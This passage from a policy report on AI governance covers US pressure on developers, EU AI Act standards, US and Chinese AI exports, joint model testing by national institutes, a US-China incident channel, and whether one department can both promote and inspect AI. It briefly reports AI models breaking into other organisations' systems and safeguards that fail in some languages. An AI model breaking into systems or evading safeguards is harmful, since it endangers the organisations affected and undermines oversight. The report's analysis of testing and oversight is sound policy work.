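However, the government is not known to have punished any developer for refusing a review. Anthropic had worked with US officials on testing Fable's safeguards before launch, so the June order was not a penalty for refusing to cooperate. The Pentagon dispute concerned how the military could use Claude. Meta was not on CAISI's list of testing partners in May, and there is no sign that its absence harmed it. If cooperation did not protect Anthropic, the threat of punishment is also a rather poor way to encourage developers to cooperate.

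Courts also limit the government. Judge Lin's ruling makes it riskier for officials to punish a company openly for its opinions, and a developer can still refuse a contract and stay in business. But her ruling came six months after the ban, while the export order caused damage within hours. A company that expects to win in court may still give in if it can't afford to lose its customers while it waits for a ruling.

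These powers also serve purposes other than safety. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, chip controls are mainly about China, and the FTC protects consumers. Even the Fable order had mixed aims. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean much more than fixing a security flaw. Making models safer therefore isn't enough to keep a developer out of trouble, because one official may want a safeguard strengthened and another may want it removed.

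The review is legally voluntary, but a developer that needs federal contracts or foreign customers takes a risk of unknown size by refusing. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Commerce could start without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control with technical limits for all AI models of concern, so developers would know in advance which abilities worry the government. Commerce would still have to establish that its authority covers remote access.

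## International standards and joint testing

US government contracts and export licences bind only companies that seek them. A technical standard can apply more widely, because companies and regulators in many countries may adopt it. Governments therefore compete to shape AI standards, and several of their testing offices have tried to agree on how to run the same test.

### How a voluntary document becomes binding

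A technical standard specifies in writing how to make, measure or document something. An AI standard might set out which records a developer keeps or how testers score a model's answers. The best-known international standards organizations are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts, many of them company employees, to committees that draft a text, take comments and vote.

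The resulting standard is voluntary until someone with power refers to it. Legislators can decide that a company following the standard meets the law's requirements. A hospital can require its software supplier by contract to follow it. A judge in a negligence case can treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. China's chatbot standard is formally only a recommendation, but the filing system gives it force.

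Members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist. If a country gets its preferred method into an ISO standard, other countries may later write that method into their laws.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on standards because its requirements are so general. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must make it "appropriately" accurate, for example, but the Act gives no figure. The details are supposed to come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, which work on AI through a joint committee called JTC 21. The normal process has five steps:

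1. The European Commission asks the two bodies for standards on particular requirements.
2. JTC 21 writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on it, in a stage called the enquiry.
4. They hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

The last step creates a "presumption of conformity", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Regulators then have to assume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) says companies "can" use the standards, so they may still choose another method. But they then have to persuade the regulator that their method is good enough.

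In 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, blamed the delay on the subject's complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. JTC 21 also had to write some parts from scratch because no existing international project covered them.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to develop standards faster. If a draft did well in the enquiry, they would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group would finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their worry is reasonable, since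 a mistake spotted during the enquiry could still end up in a document with legal weight. But companies also suffer if the law takes effect before the standards are ready and they have to guess what it requires.

The committee itself has also drawn complaints, including one to the European Ombudsman that raised the transparency of the standards bodies and the mix of experts in JTC 21. Both issues matter because unelected experts are settling questions that legislators left open, and large companies can most easily afford to send people to years of meetings.

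CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. That was 15 days before the omnibus took effect and postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission must still review and list the standard before it creates a presumption of conformity.

A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. An auditor could use EN 18286 to check that the recruitment company has a procedure for finding bias and follows it. The software might still treat applicants unfairly, so the committee also needs standards on subjects such as data, bias and accuracy.

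In the meantime, companies can prepare with drafts of the European standards, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. These help a company organise its records, and a customer may ask for an ISO certificate, but they don't create the legal presumption. Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice instead.

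### What the United States and China export

The United States leaves most standards to private bodies, and NIST contributes research, measurements and drafts. CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards for agents that can work securely with different companies' software. An international committee could also adopt the definition of a "control incident" from the American October guidance on agent incidents. Foreign regulators might then use that definition, which excludes agents that an outsider has tricked.

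The US government is also promoting exports of complete AI systems. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* describes a "full-stack" package as combining chips and servers with data systems, models, security and services such as cloud computing. For instance, a foreign health ministry could buy a single package containing a data centre, an American model to run in it and a program for reading scans.

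Groups of companies could propose AI export packages from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Approved groups get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) records that the Commerce Department received 78 applications. The packages include cybersecurity but not an independent evaluation of the model.

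China has created an international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and that November President Xi Jinping said he hoped it would support cooperation on governance rules and technological standards, according to Fudan University. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and was the first country to do so. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

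SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, though well over a third of those people live in China. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. No G7 or EU member joined at the founding, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has since invited the United States to join.

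WAICO's priorities are training, matching suppliers of AI with buyers, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards among its main functions. WAICO could influence standards without the power to impose them. If Chinese experts train a country's engineers and Chinese companies supply its models, officials there may adopt Chinese test methods because they already know them and have the manuals. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards work, considers it an open question whether members will share in the decisions or mostly end up using Chinese-led standards.

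### Whether safety rules travel with the product

William Kimmitt, the US trade official in charge of the export programme, said the programme would help build global AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration. This is plausible for some kinds of standards, because a country that has bought American servers needs compatible software, data formats and security tools, and replacing all of them is expensive.

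Built-in safeguards can also protect users in other countries. When a foreign hospital uses a model that runs in the developer's data centre, it gets the same filters as an American customer, and the developer can update them for everyone at once. The US government can attach security conditions to an export licence. The Fable 5 shutdown in June showed that American control can extend to foreign users of a hosted model.

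But control over a product is different from a safety rule. California's law on incident reports doesn't protect a country that buys an American model, and most US federal safety measures are voluntary anyway. If that country passes no law of its own, its officials may have no right to see test results or order the developer to fix a problem. The developer can also weaken a safeguard later without asking them.

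The gap is even clearer with exported Chinese models, because China's filing system doesn't cover services abroad. A foreign company could build a chatbot on a DeepSeek model without meeting any part of China's standard.

The EU has detailed rules but few frontier models to sell. A foreign developer has to follow the AI Act to sell in Europe, and may find it cheaper to use the same safety process everywhere. Legislators elsewhere can also copy the Act's text without buying anything. Vietnam has joined WAICO, but the AI law it passed in December 2025 sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's does.

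Exporting infrastructure spreads products, technical habits and whatever safeguards the seller keeps in place. Legal duties spread when another country enacts them or a company has to meet them to enter a market. The US government could narrow the gap by making its export support conditional on an independent evaluation whose results are shared with the buyer. It should also expect some customers to remember the Fable shutdown and prefer a model they can run themselves, which would weaken American control over the model's safeguards.

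### Testing the same model in several countries

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American office had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier, which probably made the change easier to agree on.

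The network has run at least three joint exercises:

| Published | Leading countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | General knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | Britain, Singapore, Japan | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

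In the first exercise, the institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1. They documented their methods, ran tests on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and then debugged the code and analysed the results together. In its published findings, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes focused on lessons about method, including how differences in method affect results. Two institutes can use the same questions and still get different scores if they word their instructions differently or if only one marks half-correct answers as right.

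Language also complicates testing. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili, or a poor translation may make the request harmless. In the second exercise, the institutes found that safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. They also found that another model could not always grade the answers reliably, so people who spoke the language still had to check them.

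Agents are harder to compare because each takes a different route through a task, and an early mistake can affect every later step. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The aim was again to improve testing methods, so the exercises don't provide a general figure for how often two institutes agree.

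Even identical tests would often produce different scores. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 30%, and two institutes each run it ten times. They would report the same number of successes only about 19% of the time. About 22% of the time, their counts would differ by three or more, so one might report two successes and the other five. Institutes therefore need to agree on the task, the number of runs, and how large a gap counts as a real disagreement.

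AISI did not name the United States among the participants in the third exercise, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list it for the second. The United States still tests models with the United Kingdom, as it did with Kimi K3 in July 2026, but smaller members gain less from that. Kenya or Singapore may never get early access to an American model, so they need test results from others that they can trust.

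The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. China is not a founding member of the network, so the US and China, the two leading AI countries, have to discuss testing elsewhere.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When they met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and steered the discussion to export controls. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until alarm over Mythos revived interest in an emergency channel in spring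 2026.

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage defines "incident".

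In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). This could be useful even between rivals, because each side could explain how it keeps an agent inside a test network without revealing its secret test questions or the flaws it has found in its own models.

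Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation. His position leaves room for a hotline but very little for enforceable shared rules.

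By early December, there was no public sign that the incident channel was operating. The two leaders were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The channel would be most valuable if an agent from one country broke into important systems in the other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A phone call alone might not convince the other side, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Logs showing what the agent was told to do would be better evidence, but sharing them could expose a company's secrets.

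Officials also need to know about an incident before they can report it. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. The United States has no national reporting requirement yet, so what it can share through the channel will depend largely on what companies notice and choose to tell the government.

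## When the same department promotes and inspects

The US Commerce Department promotes American AI models abroad and, through CAISI, looks for dangers in the same models. Britain and the EU have similar arrangements. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the ministry responsible for AI growth, and the EU AI Office both supports and supervises European AI. Only about half of the Office's staff work on safety and compliance.

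The Commerce Department says its mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department because that mission could conflict with safety. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office in 2025, he described its role as both testing and promotion, promising that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", MeriTalk reported.

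### How promotion can bend a test

Giving one department both duties can do harm even if nobody falsifies a result. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a company $100 million and remove a 2% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The delay would be worth it because it would prevent an expected $200 million in damage. But 98 times out of 100 there would have been no disaster anyway, and the official who ordered the delay would seem to have cost an American company $100 million for nothing. Any inspector would find that uncomfortable, especially one whose boss has promised to increase exports.

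The same pressure can affect earlier decisions. A department can assign its testers to foreign models, give the testers too little time or money, or keep their findings private. The evidence from CAISI is strongest for withholding findings. According to Transformer, the administration in June 2026 stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, a month after Commerce removed a web page about the office's testing agreements. In July CAISI nevertheless published its joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A department that wants to sell American AI has an obvious reason to make that exception.

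That explanation doesn't cover everything. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Those findings would have helped American sellers, so the administration may simply want tighter control over what the office publishes.

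CAISI's budget is weaker evidence that promoting AI conflicts with inspecting it. CAISI has far less money than Britain's institute, even with a federal loan that raises its funding to about $15 million this year, but the British institute's ministry also wants AI investment. A ministry that promotes growth can evidently pay for good testing if its ministers want it.

Commerce has sometimes been willing to stop an American product. In June it took Claude Fable 5 off the market, at great cost to Anthropic. But Transformer says the decision came out of a contest among the President's advisers and several business leaders, in which CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. A developer in that position has more reason to worry that nobody with power will read the test results than that the inspector will be lenient.

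In Britain, the risk is that ministers want investment and test access from the same companies. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the British government covered possible investment in data centres and sharing technical information with the institute. In the EU, regulators might be tempted to be easier on a European developer such as Mistral than on its American competitors. There is no good evidence yet that they have been. The AI Office has concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, but those companies' models did break into other organisations' systems.

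### The Atomic Energy Commission

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both encourage the industry and regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the safety work. The NRC's *History* describes how the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth.

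The AEC's role in promoting nuclear power affected what it studied and published. In the 1960s its managers favoured a new design, the breeder reactor, and moved research money to it from safety work on the reactors that utilities were buying. In 1965 the AEC updated its estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident. The new figures were worse, and the public did not see the work until 1973. By then some of the AEC's own experts had testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems would work.

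On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the act that divided the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate agency for energy research and development opened the following January, and the research agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, according to the official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025). The NRC got its own research office, so the people promoting reactors no longer decided which dangers to study.

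The NRC inherited its staff and habits from the agency it was split from. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, without serious damage, but nobody had made sure that the Three Mile Island operators learned from it. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work.

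### The Federal Aviation Administration

From its creation in 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty both to promote aviation and to make it safe. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. After an earlier fire in 1988, accident investigators had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in such holds, but the FAA refused, judging that the benefits did not justify the cost. A regulator with no duty to promote aviation might have made the same judgment, so the double duty is only part of the explanation.

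In October 1996 Congress removed promotion from the FAA's main goals and made safety the highest priority. But the legislators said they did not intend to alter the agency's organisation or functions, and they left in place a duty to encourage civil aeronautics. The FAA later required fire protection in those cargo holds, probably more because of the 110 deaths than because of the new wording.

One of the FAA's worst failures came long after the reform. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and that December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already warned pilots about the problem, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

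The FAA made the wrong decision despite a good evaluation. It had also delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees, partly because it had too few engineers. Removing promotion from the FAA's goals had not made it less dependent on the company it was inspecting.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department agency, sold offshore drilling leases, collected royalties and inspected the rigs. It brought in billions of dollars a year, so a rule that slowed drilling could cost both the government and the driller money. In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history.

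The agency had used a categorical exclusion to exempt the well from a full environmental study. Trump's permitting order encourages the use of such exclusions for data centres. The agency's rules did not require the pressure test that the crew misread on the day of the blowout. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had undermined safety.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up a month after the blowout. By October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and royalties, so inspectors no longer worked for the people who sold the leases. The commission had recommended a more independent safety agency, but all three offices still answered to the interior secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that reorganising the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses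 in its investigations and enforcement.

These cases support separating promotion from inspection only up to a point. People study these agencies because they failed, and commissions of inquiry rarely examine agencies that did both jobs well. Agencies that only inspect can fail too. The Food and Drug Administration has no duty to promote opioid sales, yet in 1995 it approved OxyContin with a label suggesting that the pill's slow release made abuse less likely.

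### The case for keeping them together

The best argument for a shared department is expertise. Testers need to know how companies build and use models, and a department that works with those companies every day can learn this more easily. It may also find it easier to recruit engineers who want to build things as well as inspect them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes putting a national AI laboratory in the Commerce Department, partly because the lab's work would fit the department's promotion of exports and international standards.

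Tests can also help sell AI to cautious buyers, but only if the buyers trust the testers, so a department that takes promotion seriously should want honest tests. However, delaying a launch costs money immediately, while the benefits of trust take years to appear.

A shared department can also be faster, because one official can settle disagreements between the staff who promote exports and the staff who test models. Someone also has to weigh the harm from delay, since an inspector who is blamed for accidents but never for lost benefits may hold back useful products for too long. Critics say the NRC does this, with some justification, although utilities were already cancelling and postponing reactors in 1974, before it opened.

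Companies also share more with officials they don't fear. In aviation, for example, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names before passing on the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them. This is a good reason to separate AI testers from the officials who impose penalties, but a much weaker reason to put them under the officials who promote sales.

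Britain's institute is the strongest example in favour of a shared department. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Which ministry the testers belong to may matter less when they have that kind of access.

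### What each remedy would fix

The Trump administration has been moving control of CAISI towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes a plan for three senior officials to report to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

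This could get test results to decision-makers sooner, but the White House promotes AI at least as hard as Commerce does and is no more stable. In November, Trump replaced Cairncross, who had at times clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how much oversight to impose, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

Outside the administration, the main proposals differ in what they cost and which failures they would prevent:

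| Remedy | Main cost | Failure it would prevent | Failure that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agency | A new law, a larger permanent budget and years of hiring | A commerce secretary choosing the tests or holding back the results | A president who fires its head, or a Congress that underfunds it |
| Federally funded research centres | Contracts, and extra time in each review | Mistakes that nobody outside the testing agency can catch | Pressure from the department that pays the centre |
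| Licensed private auditors | Fees paid by developers, and an office to license the auditors | A government with too few staff to check every company | Auditors who go easy on their clients |
| Required publication | Staff time, careful editing and perhaps less cooperation from developers | Buried or softened results | Weak tests, and bad results that nobody acts on |

A fully independent agency would be the slowest remedy, and its independence can erode. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and the next year President Trump fired one of its commissioners. A separate AI agency would still have its own budget and a director who is not also responsible for promoting exports. Congress could strengthen it by giving the director a fixed term and charging AI developers fees, just as fees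 from the nuclear industry already pay for most of the NRC's work.

The bill that has gone furthest would not create one. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill, which would give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment.

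The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the centre inside NIST. The commerce secretary "may" study moving it, but only to another part of the Commerce Department, which is roughly what the Interior Department did with its rig inspectors. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which would be useful if the secretary were reluctant to pass them on. But the centre would have no enforcement power, and its legal basis would expire after five years.

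The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information that the developer gives the centre. This should encourage companies to cooperate. But if testers used a company's confidential data to find a serious danger, a regulator might have to prove the danger again from other evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centres check the National Security Agency's benchmark. The centres already have the buildings and staff, so this is one of the cheaper ways to get a second opinion. They are independent of AI developers but depend on the Pentagon. They would be good at catching a technical mistake but less reliable if the defence secretary wanted a particular answer, as he did in the dispute with Anthropic.

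**Licensed private auditors** could start with the companies that CAISI has no time to inspect. The 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving too much of an inspection to people paid by the manufacturer. Licensing could also bring back the conflict between promoting and inspecting, because the FRONTIER Act would put Commerce in charge of licensing the auditors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft would have given that job to CAISI.

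The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and the body assigned the evaluators, an evaluator could be strict without fear of losing its next contract. Congress could add this to the FRONTIER Act and still keep private auditors.

**Requiring publication** is the cheapest remedy and the one that best addresses what has gone wrong at CAISI. Congress could require the office to list every model it tests, with the dates, the kind of access it had, the main results and whether the developer fixed the problems. A fixed deadline would stop a secretary from delaying bad news indefinitely. The House bill leaves publication to the director and keeps information supplied by developers confidential unless they agree to release it.

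The main risk of a duty to publish is that developers would stop volunteering their models. That risk looks modest, since Britain's institute publishes unflattering results and still gets models from OpenAI. A duty to publish would not have saved the passengers in Ethiopia, since the FAA could have published its estimate and kept the planes flying. But publishing the estimate would have made that decision much harder to defend, and airlines could have grounded the planes themselves.

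Congress could require publication now and put off the harder question of whether to create a separate agency until it decides whether anyone may block a model's release. Without that power, even an independent CAISI could only give advice. If Commerce gets the power, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, the secretary who promotes American models abroad would also decide whether to suspend them, which would make the case for a separate agency much stronger.
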